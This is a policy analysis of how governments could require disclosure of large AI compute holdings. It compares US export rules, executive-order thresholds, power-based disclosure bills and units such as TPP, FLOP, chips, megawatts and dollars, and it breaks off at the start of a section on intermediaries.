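BIS sent out a mandatory survey, which it later called a pilot, on 26 January 2024, before the regulation was in place. According to the Federal Register, the survey went to companies that BIS had identified as developing, or planning to develop, the most capable models. A White House fact sheet from the same month said those developers must also report large clusters able to train such models.

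BIS therefore obtained some information about clusters from developers, possibly including cloud companies that also trained their own models. A company that only rented out chips did not match the description of those surveyed, although the order's cluster clause plainly covered it. The answers are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many clusters the companies reported or whether the government learned anything it could not have found in the press.

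Public comment on the draft regulation closed on 11 October 2024, little more than three months before the change of administration. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Commerce appears never to have finalised the draft or formally withdrawn it, and without a final regulation the quarterly notices never began. The precedent shows that a government can define a reportable cluster and survey the leading developers, but it provides almost no evidence about whether regular reports from compute owners would be accurate, complete or useful.

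### The export rule of November 2026

An export control now does more than any other US rule to make companies ask who is using large amounts of compute. Chinese companies cannot legally buy the most advanced American AI chips, but for several years many could apparently rent them in other countries. Data centres in Southeast Asia grew quickly to serve them. On 15 November, BIS (2026) announced a rule meant to stop companies from using "remote computing arrangements" to get around the chip restrictions. The rule took effect four days later.

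A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance). These are companies based in Macau or in one of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran, and companies whose ultimate parent is based there. TPP is the US export-control measure of a chip's speed, weighted by the bit length of the numbers it handles.

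At 15,832 TPP per chip, 758 H100s exceed the limit, according to the National Law Review (2026). So do 223 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, which means four racks of 72 are over the limit. A cluster of 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations at 40% of its peak speed. Measured by 16-bit speed, the BIS threshold is more than a hundred times lower than the order's. A renter with that much compute could do useful work on smaller models or serve a finished one, but could not realistically train a frontier model.

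#### Counting access across linked data centres

BIS counts only the compute that restricted companies can use, not the data centre's total size. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the count covers the access these companies receive at one data centre or across "linked data centers". Two Chinese customers with 400 H100s each would therefore exceed the limit together, though neither would alone.

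Data centres are linked if they share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them so that they work as a unified whole, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The connection can be purely digital. An operator that gives a Chinese customer 400 H100s in Malaysia and another 400 in Indonesia exceeds the limit if its software pools the two sites, but is under the limit at each site if the two run separately.

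This test is much broader than the network-speed test in Executive Order 14110. It suits rented compute, since a customer can spread many kinds of work over distant sites without the fast connections that a large training run requires. It is also less precise, because lawyers could disagree about whether two data centres operate "as a unified whole", whereas an engineer can measure whether a link carries 300 gigabits per second. Morrison Foerster advised operators to consider whether to separate the compute that serves restricted customers from the rest, which some might do simply to stay below the limit.

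An older provision uses a percentage. BIS now says that since 2023 a supplier has needed a licence if a restricted company is the exclusive or primary remote user of a data centre, meaning that it uses more than 50% of the compute. The two tests catch different arrangements:

| H100s in the data centre | H100s rented to Chinese companies | Over 12 million TPP? | One customer over 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
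| 500 | 500, all to one customer | No (7.9 million) | Yes |
| 1,000 | 800, all to one customer | Yes (12.7 million) | Yes |
| 10,000 | 1,000, all to one customer | Yes (15.8 million) | No |
| 100,000 | 700, all to one customer | No (11.1 million) | No |

A percentage test alone would let a very large data centre rent thousands of chips to a restricted company, while a fixed limit alone would not cover a small data centre that served only such a company. Anyone drafting a disclosure threshold for compute would face the same choice and could sensibly use both.

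#### What the supplier has to find out

The licence duty depends on the supplier's knowledge, which in US export law includes being aware of a high probability that something is true or will happen. A supplier cannot protect itself by asking no questions, because under the new rule it can show it lacked knowledge only if it has obtained information about the data centre's own know-your-customer checks and can give that information to BIS.

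Those checks must establish whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls the data centre's customers. According to National Law Review, BIS included this requirement to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings or spin-offs. If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of the prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

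Suppose a chip supplier is about to ship 1,000 H100s to an operator in Japan. The operator says its main customer is a Singapore company but will not say who owns it. The supplier has no proof of a Chinese parent, but if it ships without resolving the question of ownership, the law treats it as having known. The supplier can insist on an answer, apply for a licence or cancel the sale.

Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that the rule also covers indirect benefits. A supplier may need a licence if the data centre's customer is unrestricted but uses the compute to train or supply models for a restricted company. This is hard for a chip supplier to discover, because it depends on what its customer's customer does with the compute.

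The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later gives Chinese companies access above the limit, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs authorisation. The operator can therefore be liable even if it had no part in importing the chips. Suppliers that ship without a licence have to warn buyers of this rule.

Data centres that served restricted companies before the rule appeared must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026, if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Applying by then is not enough, so operators depend on how quickly BIS decides each case. The provision applies to those providing "significant" compute, which the rule does not define, though WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the same 12 million TPP. The firm also questioned whether BIS has the legal authority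 to regulate compute as a service.

#### How much of this reaches the government

Suppliers keep most of the information in their own files. BIS can demand to see it, but suppliers do not regularly send BIS a list of their customers' customers. BIS will learn more from the licence applications, and the 90-day provision could give it an unusually good first list of foreign data centres serving Chinese companies. That depends on operators coming forward, and an operator that applies reveals an arrangement that BIS may already consider illegal under the 50% test. BIS recommends voluntary self-disclosure in such cases.

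Another part of the rule looks much more like a disclosure duty. Advanced chips now need a licence to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also describes a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates. For the first five countries, the supplier needs no licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent is based in the United States, but must report the shipments to BIS every month.

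Each report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date, according to another article in the National Law Review (2026). The report is due on the first business day of the next month. BIS could use these details to add up, within weeks, how much compute each American group is sending to a country such as Malaysia. A general rule for reporting purchases could copy most of this form.

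The reports cover only a small part of the market, however, because the rule doesn't apply to chips that stay in the United States. An American company could install 100,000 H100s in Ohio without reporting anything under the rule, and so could a data centre there that rented them all to a Chinese company. The rule can help BIS trace chips in a few countries, but it gives no warning of most large training efforts, which are more likely to take place in the United States.

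### The exemption it replaced

The new rule also formally repealed an earlier attempt to control chips worldwide. BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have required licences for advanced chips across much of the world but exempted small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) per customer per year. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

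The new figure of 12 million is less than half the old one, and the change is larger than those numbers suggest because the old exemption was an annual allowance for buying chips. A customer that used it fully for three years could have built up 80.7 million TPP, or about 5,100 H100s, without a licence. The new limit applies to the compute that restricted companies can use at any one time, and it does not grow from year to year.

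A seller can easily check a yearly allowance against its own sales, although it may not know what the customer has bought elsewhere. A limit on total access is closer to what regulators worry about, but only someone who can see inside the data centre can measure that access. A purchase threshold involves the same choice, since it could count each year's orders or everything the buyer holds.

In between, the administration considered another system, and a draft circulated in early March 2026. On 5 March, Commerce said that its new rules would not resemble Biden's, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". People who knew the draft told Reuters that it also seemed quite burdensome. Freifeld (2026) reported that the administration had withdrawn the draft by 13 March, and that a former official attributed the withdrawal to internal disagreement over how to pursue global AI dominance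 while protecting national security. Companies have faced three federal approaches to chip exports in under two years, and even a modest reporting system would be costly to run if its units and limits changed that often.

### Bills that measure electricity

Two bills in Congress would use a simpler measure, power demand. Senator Mark Warner's S. 5054, the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (2026), would require reports from operators of data centres with a demand of 25 megawatts or more. A House bill, H.R. 9183, sets its threshold at 50 megawatts. At the rate that Sastry and colleagues estimated for a 20,000-chip cluster, 25 megawatts is roughly enough for 20,000 H100s and 50 megawatts for 40,000. Either bill could therefore cover sites well below the threshold in Executive Order 14110.

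Warner's bill would require an operator to file an initial disclosure, with estimates for the first year, at least 180 days before the data centre opened. After that, the operator would report annually on monthly electricity use and peak demand, long-term power contracts, on-site generation, backup power, water and emissions. The reports would go to the Energy Department and the Environmental Protection Agency, or to the state if the state chose to collect them. The federal agencies would publish them every year.

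The initial disclosure is more useful for early warning than the annual reports. It gives six months' notice, at least as much as Commerce's 2024 proposal would have given. The annual reports would arrive much later, because each is due by 31 December and covers the previous calendar year. Electricity used in January 2027 might not be reported until the end of 2028, by which time a developer could have trained and replaced several models.

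The figures would give a rough upper limit on a site's compute. Operators would have to report power usage effectiveness, which is the total energy a data centre uses divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. If a site has a peak demand of 100 megawatts and a ratio of 1.25, about 80 megawatts reach the equipment. Dividing that by each server's power draw per chip gives the largest number of chips the site could run.

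But the disclosure section does not require operators to say what the equipment is. Those 80 megawatts might supply AI chips, ordinary web servers or storage, and newer AI chips do more work with the same power. Operators would not have to report the number or type of chips, who owns them, or whether anyone uses them to train models. They also would not have to name the companies renting the chips, even if Anthropic rented an entire site.

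The bill's tax section comes closer to identifying AI use. It would deny a tax break to data centres that contain at least one graphics processor, such as an H100, and devote at least 20% of the facility to developing or operating AI. An operator would presumably have to calculate that share for its tax return, but the disclosure section does not require it to publish the figure. Requiring that would make the reports considerably more useful for little extra work.

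Two exemptions could also leave out important sites. Data centres that the federal government owns and operates only for itself would not file under these provisions. Those that serve both the government and private customers would file only what the White House budget office prescribed. Many large cloud sites might fall into this second group, since one federal customer is enough. An operator with four neighbouring buildings of 20 megawatts each might argue that none of them reaches the threshold, because the disclosure section, unlike the tax section, does not expressly cover groups of structures.

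Enforcement would be much stronger than under the 2024 proposal. An operator could owe up to $50,000 a day for negligently failing to report and up to $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million a year, for knowingly failing to report. The agencies could check its figures with the electric utility, and a confidentiality agreement could not stop the utility from answering. This outside check is the best argument for measuring power, because the utility would notice a 100-megawatt draw from the grid even if the company kept its chip orders private.

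### Reporting in Europe and Malaysia

The European Union already collects energy figures from much smaller data centres. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive set the threshold at 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, a fiftieth of Warner's level and enough for perhaps 400 H100s. Few important AI sites would fall below that, but many ordinary server halls are above it, and an official would have trouble telling them apart without information about the chips.

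Malaysia may go further. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose both their imports of graphics processors and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If a site reported importing 10,000 H100s but used only enough electricity to run 2,000, officials would have reason to ask whether the rest were idle, not yet installed or no longer there. If the American and Malaysian governments agreed to share their records, they could also check Malaysian imports against the monthly reports that American suppliers send to BIS.

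## In what unit, and how high, should a compute threshold be set?

Governments have measured compute in total training FLOP, operations per second, total processing performance (TPP), chips and megawatts, and a legislature could also use dollars. The unit can matter more than the number. For example, a site with 10,000 of Nvidia's new Rubin chips is well over the 2023 order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second if the regulator counts 8-bit operations, but well under it if the regulator counts 16-bit operations.

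### Six candidate units

| Unit | What it tracks | When the figure exists | Who can measure it | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP | Work put into one model | As an estimate before training, exactly only afterwards | Developer, with a check by its compute provider | Depends on what counts as training |
| Cluster FLOP/s | Top speed of the hardware | At the order | Buyer, seller, or anyone with the chip count and the datasheet | Changes with the type of arithmetic |
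| TPP | Top speed, weighted by bit length | At the order | The same people | Can credit a chip for arithmetic its owner never uses |
| Number of chips | Hardware delivered | At the order | Buyer, seller, customs officer, auditor | Treats old and new chips alike |
| Megawatts | Size of the site | When the operator arranges its power supply | Operator and electric utility | Includes other equipment, and newer chips do more per watt |
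| Dollars | Money spent | At the contract | Both parties and their auditors | Prices differ between buyers and change over time |

Training FLOP suits laws about models better than laws about purchases. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the total compute used in training to the distance a car has travelled. A buyer cannot know that total when it orders the chips, and a cloud company may never find it out. A legislature can still use training FLOP indirectly, by working out how large a cluster someone would need to train a frontier model in a given time.

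Outsiders also have trouble checking training FLOP, whereas a regulator can already check a compute purchase from an invoice. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the rules in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all of them relied on developers' own figures. Cloud billing records show which chips a customer used and for how many hours, which is enough for a rough check, but they don't cover a company's own data centres or combine a customer's use of several providers. A tamper-resistant meter on the chip would be better, but Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and another four years to get enough of them into use.

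Spending can be a poor guide to how much compute one company has relative to another, though dollars look like the simplest unit. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, gives reported cloud spending for 2025 of $16.3 billion for OpenAI and $6.8 billion for Anthropic, or 42% as much. But at the end of that year Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, by a rival's estimate, which was 74% of OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less by using Amazon's and Google's chips. A threshold of $10 billion a year would have covered OpenAI and missed Anthropic, although Epoch AI thinks Anthropic had about two-thirds of OpenAI's computing power.

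A count of chips has the opposite problem, because it is exact but counts fast and slow chips equally. One Rubin chip does almost nine times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, while Amazon's Trainium2, which Anthropic uses in large numbers, does about two-thirds as many as an H100. If a law set the threshold at 10,000 chips, a buyer could stay under it and get almost nine times as much compute by waiting for Rubin chips instead of buying H100s.

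A threshold in megawatts goes out of date for the same reason. By Epoch AI's figures, a megawatt of computing equipment can run about 690 H100s, or about 480 of the newer GB200 chips, which together provide as much compute as 1,200 H100s. NVIDIA describes a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin chips, or 400 per megawatt. At 8-bit precision, those 400 chips provide as much compute as about 3,500 H100s. A power threshold set for H100s would therefore exempt fewer Rubin chips but about five times as much compute.

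### Why a speed limit must name its arithmetic

Chips can represent each number with 16 bits, 8 bits or fewer, which engineers call the number's precision. Using fewer bits makes the arithmetic faster but less precise. Developers once trained models mostly with 16-bit numbers, but chipmakers now design chips for training with 8 and even 4 bits.

NVIDIA (2023) lists the H100's peak speed with sparsity as 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 3,958 trillion at 8 bits. Without sparsity, the peaks are 989 trillion and 1,979 trillion, so a threshold of 10^20 operations per second equals about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits or 50,500 at 8 bits. Someone who used the datasheet's 8-bit figure, which assumes sparsity, would get 25,300.

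The gap is wider for newer chips. Rubin's peak speeds are 4 quadrillion operations per second at 16 bits, 17.5 quadrillion at 8 bits and 35 quadrillion for 4-bit training, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute in 10 Years*. Reaching 10^20 operations per second therefore takes 25,000 Rubin chips at 16 bits, about 5,700 at 8 bits and about 2,900 at 4 bits. A rule that doesn't name a precision doesn't set a fixed threshold, and a company that preferred not to file would choose the lower 16-bit figure.

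TPP was designed to reduce this problem. It is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,830 at either 16-bit (989 × 16) or 8-bit (1,979 × 8) precision. Rubin's TPP still varies, from 64,000 at 16-bit to 140,000 at 8-bit or for 4-bit training. The highest figure is about twice the lowest, compared with nearly nine times in plain operations per second. A drafter can remove the remaining ambiguity by requiring the highest figure.

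Researchers often compare chips using a third unit, the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) defines it as a chip's peak 8-bit speed, without sparsity, divided by the H100's. A million of Google's seventh-generation TPU chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI cautions that chips also differ in ways this figure leaves out, such as memory or connection speed. These differences hardly matter for a disclosure threshold, since the aim is to decide who files a form. But a law should probably use TPP, or a speed at a stated precision, and keep the H100 as an illustration, because few people will remember the H100 in ten years.

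### The same cluster in six units

The table below converts between the main figures. It assumes H100s doing useful work at 40% of their peak 16-bit rate without sparsity. Power is 1,453 watts per chip, Epoch AI's estimate for the chip and its share of the server and other computing equipment, excluding cooling. The rental price is $1.95 an hour, Epoch AI's central estimate of what Anthropic effectively paid in 2024 for the equivalent of one H100.

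| Starting figure | H100s | Peak FLOP/s at 16 bits | TPP | Power | Rent for a year | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 16 | 1.6 × 10^16 | 253,000 | 23 kilowatts | $270,000 | 500 years |
| 12 million TPP | 758 | 7.5 × 10^17 | 12 million | 1.1 megawatts | $13 million | 10.6 years |
| 25 megawatts | 17,200 | 1.7 × 10^19 | 272 million | 25 megawatts | $294 million | 170 days |
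| 50 megawatts | 34,400 | 3.4 × 10^19 | 545 million | 50 megawatts | $588 million | 85 days |
| 10^20 FLOP/s at 8 bits | 50,500 | 5 × 10^19 | 800 million | 73 megawatts | $863 million | 58 days |
| $1 billion of rent a year | 58,500 | 5.8 × 10^19 | 927 million | 85 megawatts | $1 billion | 50 days |
| 10^20 FLOP/s at 16 bits | 101,000 | 10^20 | 1.6 billion | 147 megawatts | $1.7 billion | 29 days |

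The 2023 order's limit and the export rule's 12 million TPP differ so much because the export rule is meant to deny compute to certain Chinese companies, not to find the next large training effort.

The figures in the power rows depend on which loads a law counts. Senator Warner's bill would measure the demand of a whole data centre. If cooling and other overheads added 25% to the computing load, only 20 megawatts of a 25-megawatt site would reach the computing equipment, enough for about 13,800 H100s instead of 17,200. With Rubin chips at the density of Nvidia's 100-megawatt design, a 25-megawatt site would hold 10,000 chips and have a peak of 1.75 × 10^20 8-bit operations per second. If the regulator counted 8-bit operations, a power threshold that seemed low compared with the 2023 order's limit would then cover only sites already over that limit.

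The dollar figures are the least certain. On these assumptions, 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs $137 million, or between $105 million and $176 million across Epoch AI's 2024 price range of $1.50 to $2.50 an hour. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, put the cost at only $70 million. They used a slightly lower rental price, $1.80 an hour, but most of the gap must come from assuming that each chip does more work per hour. Their total implies about 39 million chip-hours, which would require 72% of the H100's 16-bit peak or 36% of its 8-bit peak. The 8-bit figure is much more plausible, so the dollar estimate also depends on numerical precision.

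A dollar threshold also has to treat buying and renting separately. A company that buys chips pays upfront for several years of use, while a company that rents the same chips pays month by month. If both had to report at $1 billion a year, the buyer would reach that limit with a much smaller cluster than the renter.

### The levels researchers have proposed

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements, four of which set compute thresholds. Aaron Scher and colleagues want an agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Andrea Miotti and colleagues would license large training runs and ban the largest, as would Anthony Aguirre. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a worldwide mechanism for pausing AI development.

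| Proposal | Regulated above, total FLOP | Regulated above, speed | Prohibited above, total FLOP | Prohibited above, speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | 16 H100s | 10^24 | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 | 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) | 10^27 | 10^19 FLOP/s (about 10,100 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10^25 | 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) | 10^27 | 10^20 FLOP/s (about 101,000 H100s) |
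| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None | None | 10^25 | None |

The H100 figures in brackets assume 16-bit arithmetic. "Regulated" means monitored in Scher's proposal and licensed in Miotti's and Aguirre's. Scher and colleagues would also prohibit using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further.

The limit of 16 H100s fits the rest of Scher's plan, though it is far lower than the limit of 101,000. Running at 40% of their peak, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, the point at which Scher would start monitoring a training run, and five years to reach the prohibited 10^24. The plan depends on moving nearly all AI chips into monitored facilities, because its supporters fear that better methods will eventually let someone build a dangerous AI system with little hardware. If they are right, many small unmonitored clusters would defeat the plan.

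Similarly, a cluster running at either of Aguirre's speed limits would take a little over nine months to reach the matching limit on total FLOP. Under Miotti's limits, it would take almost eight years. Both proposals set the same limits on total FLOP, so Miotti's speed limits are much stricter. They leave a wide margin in case a developer runs its chips more efficiently or for longer than expected.

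All four restrict what people may do with compute, and none is a proposal for a purchase report. A government that only wants to know who has compute needs a different calculation for each purpose.

A threshold meant to give early warning should depend on how quickly a buyer could train a frontier model. At 40% of 16-bit peak, a 10^26 FLOP training run takes about 32,500 H100s for 90 days, 16,200 for 180 days or 8,000 for a year. Frontier developers compete on speed and are unlikely to spend a year on one run, so a threshold of around 16,000 H100s, or 260 million TPP, would cover nearly every buyer likely to train a frontier model. That is less than a sixth of the 2023 order's threshold when measured at 16 bits and about a third when measured at 8 bits.

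Tracing diverted chips calls for a threshold close to Scher's, or no minimum at all. A per-cluster threshold at any level isn't much use for assessing concentration or financial exposure. For that, an authority would want to know a company's total holdings, or the dollars it has committed, across all its sites.

### How low a government can check

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that data centres nobody has tried to conceal become impossible to find below roughly the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, which they put at 10 megawatts. A site of that size needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a small building. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size.

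A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container. Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller sites, because there are many more of them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. They warn that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis, and that an owner who deliberately hides a site might conceal 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

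This gives some support to a limit of about 16,000 H100s, because a regulator could look for sites that large whose owners had not filed. BIS seems to have had a similar size in mind in May 2025, when it told exporters to look harder at data centres above 10 megawatts, as National Law Review noted. Below that size the regulator would have to rely on sales records, though these are fairly good for AI chips. Only a few companies make the chips and their memory, so Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking new chips from the factory would work at almost any threshold. A low limit is therefore workable if sellers report, but risky if only buyers do.

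### Who would have to report today

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading American developers were using at the end of 2025. The last column below compares each estimate with 10^20 operations per second at 8 bits.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, central estimate | 90% range | Multiple of 10^20 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 | 34 |
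| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 | 31 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 | 24 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 | 20 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 | 12 |

Every threshold in the conversion table would cover all five, even if the estimates were wrong by a factor of five. The estimates are also a year old, and OpenAI has committed to spend about three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025. By contrast, at the end of 2023, two months after the executive order, OpenAI used an estimated 103,000 H100-equivalents in total, which was about the order's threshold for a single cluster, counted at 16 bits.

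These totals describe use across many sites, and the 2023 order counted each cluster separately. But some single sites now exceed the order's limit. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Indiana campus, built for Anthropic, held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to 470,000 H100s. That is nine times the limit when measured in 8-bit operations. Amazon owns those chips and Anthropic uses them, so a rule based on possession would require Amazon to report.

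The owners form a small group as well. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the total sold by then at about 20 million H100-equivalents. Everyone else together therefore owned about 5.8 million, which puts a ceiling on the number of further filers:

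| Limit on total holdings, in H100-equivalents | Greatest possible number of owners outside the largest five |
|---|---|
| 50,500 | 115 |
| 16,200 | 360 |
| 10,000 | 580 |
| 758 | 7,700 |

The true numbers must be far lower at the upper levels, because the ceiling assumes that all the other owners hold exactly the minimum. Many owners would also be outside the United States; Koopmanschap and Barten attribute about 1.1 million H100-equivalents to China. A limit of 16,200 might produce about a hundred filers worldwide, though that is a guess. An agency could still manage that many, though it is several times the zero to 15 that BIS expected in 2024.

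Most of these filers would not be frontier developers. The five frontier developers in Epoch AI's estimates used about 6.1 million of the perhaps 16 million H100-equivalents in operation. The rest ran advertising systems, served cloud customers or belonged to companies and governments elsewhere. If the aim is to find new frontier developers, the agency would have to sort through many unrelated reports.

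Raising the threshold wouldn't single out frontier developers. By Epoch AI's central estimates, a threshold of 1 million H100-equivalents would cover OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but Meta's laboratory would fall 4,000 short. Several cloud companies would still be covered, while new laboratories, which regulators know least about, would be well below the threshold.

### Is compute a good guide to risk?

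Heim and Koessler made the best-known case for compute thresholds in 2024, when the executive order was in force and the EU had just adopted its AI Act. They argued that training compute was the best available first filter for identifying models that deserved closer scrutiny. A developer can easily estimate it before training, an outside compute provider can check it without seeing the model, and a high threshold exempts small companies. Other metrics did worse on at least one of these criteria.

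They also argued that a compute threshold is hard to evade. A developer can tailor a model's training to a particular test without changing much else about the model, but using less compute with the same methods produces a weaker model, so there is good reason to exclude it.

Heim and Koessler argued that more compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, that fewer errors tend to mean more ability, and that more ability tends to mean more risk. Because each of these relationships is weak, they called compute a "very crude proxy" and wanted it to trigger notification and testing. The precautions a developer must take would then depend on the test results. They were partly answering the researcher Sara Hooker, who had argued that compute was a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds would soon be obsolete.

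#### Better algorithms

Hooker's second point has held up well. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. At that rate, a result that took 10^26 FLOP would take about 6 × 10^24 three years later. A developer that needed 101,000 H100s for 29 days could then get the same result in the same time with 6,300. Improvements after the main training run can add more, and Heim and Koessler cited estimates that they were equivalent to between five and 20 times the original compute.

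Heim and Koessler replied that this change is gradual, so governments can adjust. That is a fair answer if the threshold is only a filter, but a poor one if it is meant to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability, because clusters too small to find will eventually be able to train such models.

Better algorithms weaken a purchase threshold less if it aims to identify the largest efforts. Owners of large clusters can use those algorithms too, and a company with 500,000 chips can still try things that a company with 5,000 can't. The larger company's report remains informative even if nobody can say what 10^26 FLOP will produce next year. But the report won't help an authority find a small group that repeats last year's frontier work with fewer chips.

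#### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model can gain much of the stronger model's ability with a fraction of the compute, and the developer may not count the resources used to develop the stronger model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to develop. That figure left out the cost of R1, the stronger model from which V3 had learned.

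This is a serious loophole in a rule about models, but a rule about hardware closes part of it, because the chips that trained the teacher appear in their owner's report however the owner accounts for each model's compute. A small company that distils somebody else's model over the internet would not appear, because it needs few chips of its own. Only the teacher's owner or its cloud provider could notice the distillation.

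#### Compute used after training

A training threshold also leaves out the compute used to run a finished model. Over a popular model's life, this may be several orders of magnitude more than the compute used to train it, according to the same law-journal article.

This objection favours a purchase threshold. Chips count towards their owner's total whether they train a model, answer users or run thousands of AI agents, so the threshold covers the ability to run a model at scale as well as the ability to build one. The drawback is that the report doesn't distinguish running models from building them. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, observes that cloud providers can tell training from serving customers, but that telling safety research from research on stronger models is harder. Ansari reports that automatic classifiers recognised AI training with 95%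 accuracy in experiments with cooperative customers. Nobody has systematically tested them on customers trying to disguise their work.

Compute is also not perfectly interchangeable. Gan notes that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it might end up with leased or dedicated hardware badly suited to its needs. The 2023 order used its network test to single out clusters suited to large training runs. A new rule could instead ask filers to state the network speed, so no one would have a reason to design a cluster just below a speed cutoff.

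### What to count

Heim and Koessler thought the exact method of measuring training compute did not matter much, because the compute used in the largest runs was growing fourfold each year. They recommended counting only the main run, following guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Later fine-tuning usually added about 1%, and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew. That advice is now dated, because developers have put much more compute into reinforcement learning, which California's law includes in its total.

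Casper and colleagues disagreed with the industry guidance more fundamentally. The guidance let developers leave out repeated calculations and abandoned branches of a project when counting compute. They expected companies near a threshold to move work into whatever category was exempt to stay under it. The exemptions matter for those companies but make no practical difference for a company ten times over the limit.

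Their paper sets out seven principles for counting the compute and cost of developing a model:

| Principle | Does it suit a purchase threshold? |
|---|---|
| Count everything spent on the project, including failed runs and teacher models | Yes, as a rule that all AI chips count whatever their use |
| Leave out free resources that others had already released | Hardly applies, since chips are not free |
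| Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society | No, because the owner can reassign the chips |
| Allow reasonable estimates | Yes, for rented capacity and future deliveries |
| Require itemised reports that an auditor can check | Yes |
| Set separate triggers for cost and compute | Yes |
| Update the thresholds and methods regularly | Yes |

Under the third principle, Casper and colleagues would let a developer subtract the compute used for safety testing from a model's total, so that the developer is not penalised for testing. A similar exemption for chip purchases would defeat the purpose of early warning, because a laboratory that buys 20,000 chips for safety research could train a frontier model on them instead. The duty to disclose is also light enough for safety researchers to meet.

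Separate triggers for cost and compute would help with several of the problems above. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer can pay people to produce training data, which is expensive but takes no compute, or have a machine produce it, which is cheap but takes a lot. Similarly, a purchaser can rent a service at a fixed price without learning which chips it runs on, so only the dollar figure is reliable. It can also get chips at a steep discount from a supplier that is investing in it, so the price understates how much compute it has acquired.

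A workable rule might therefore require a report from anyone who either acquires more than 260 million TPP or commits more than $300 million a year to renting AI compute. The two thresholds are roughly equivalent at 2024 prices. The filer would state the number and model of the chips, their peak speed at 8 and 16 bits without sparsity, the network speed, the power supply and the price. These facts are already in the purchase contract or the manufacturer's datasheet, and an official could use them to recalculate the cluster's size in any other unit.

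## Who should report compute that is rented or bought through intermediaries?

A reporting duty on anyone who acquires more than 260 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, is easy to apply when one company orders, owns and uses the chips. But large orders often pass through several companies. The legal owner may exist only to hold the chips, and the developer that trains on them may not own any of them.

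### From chip maker to developer

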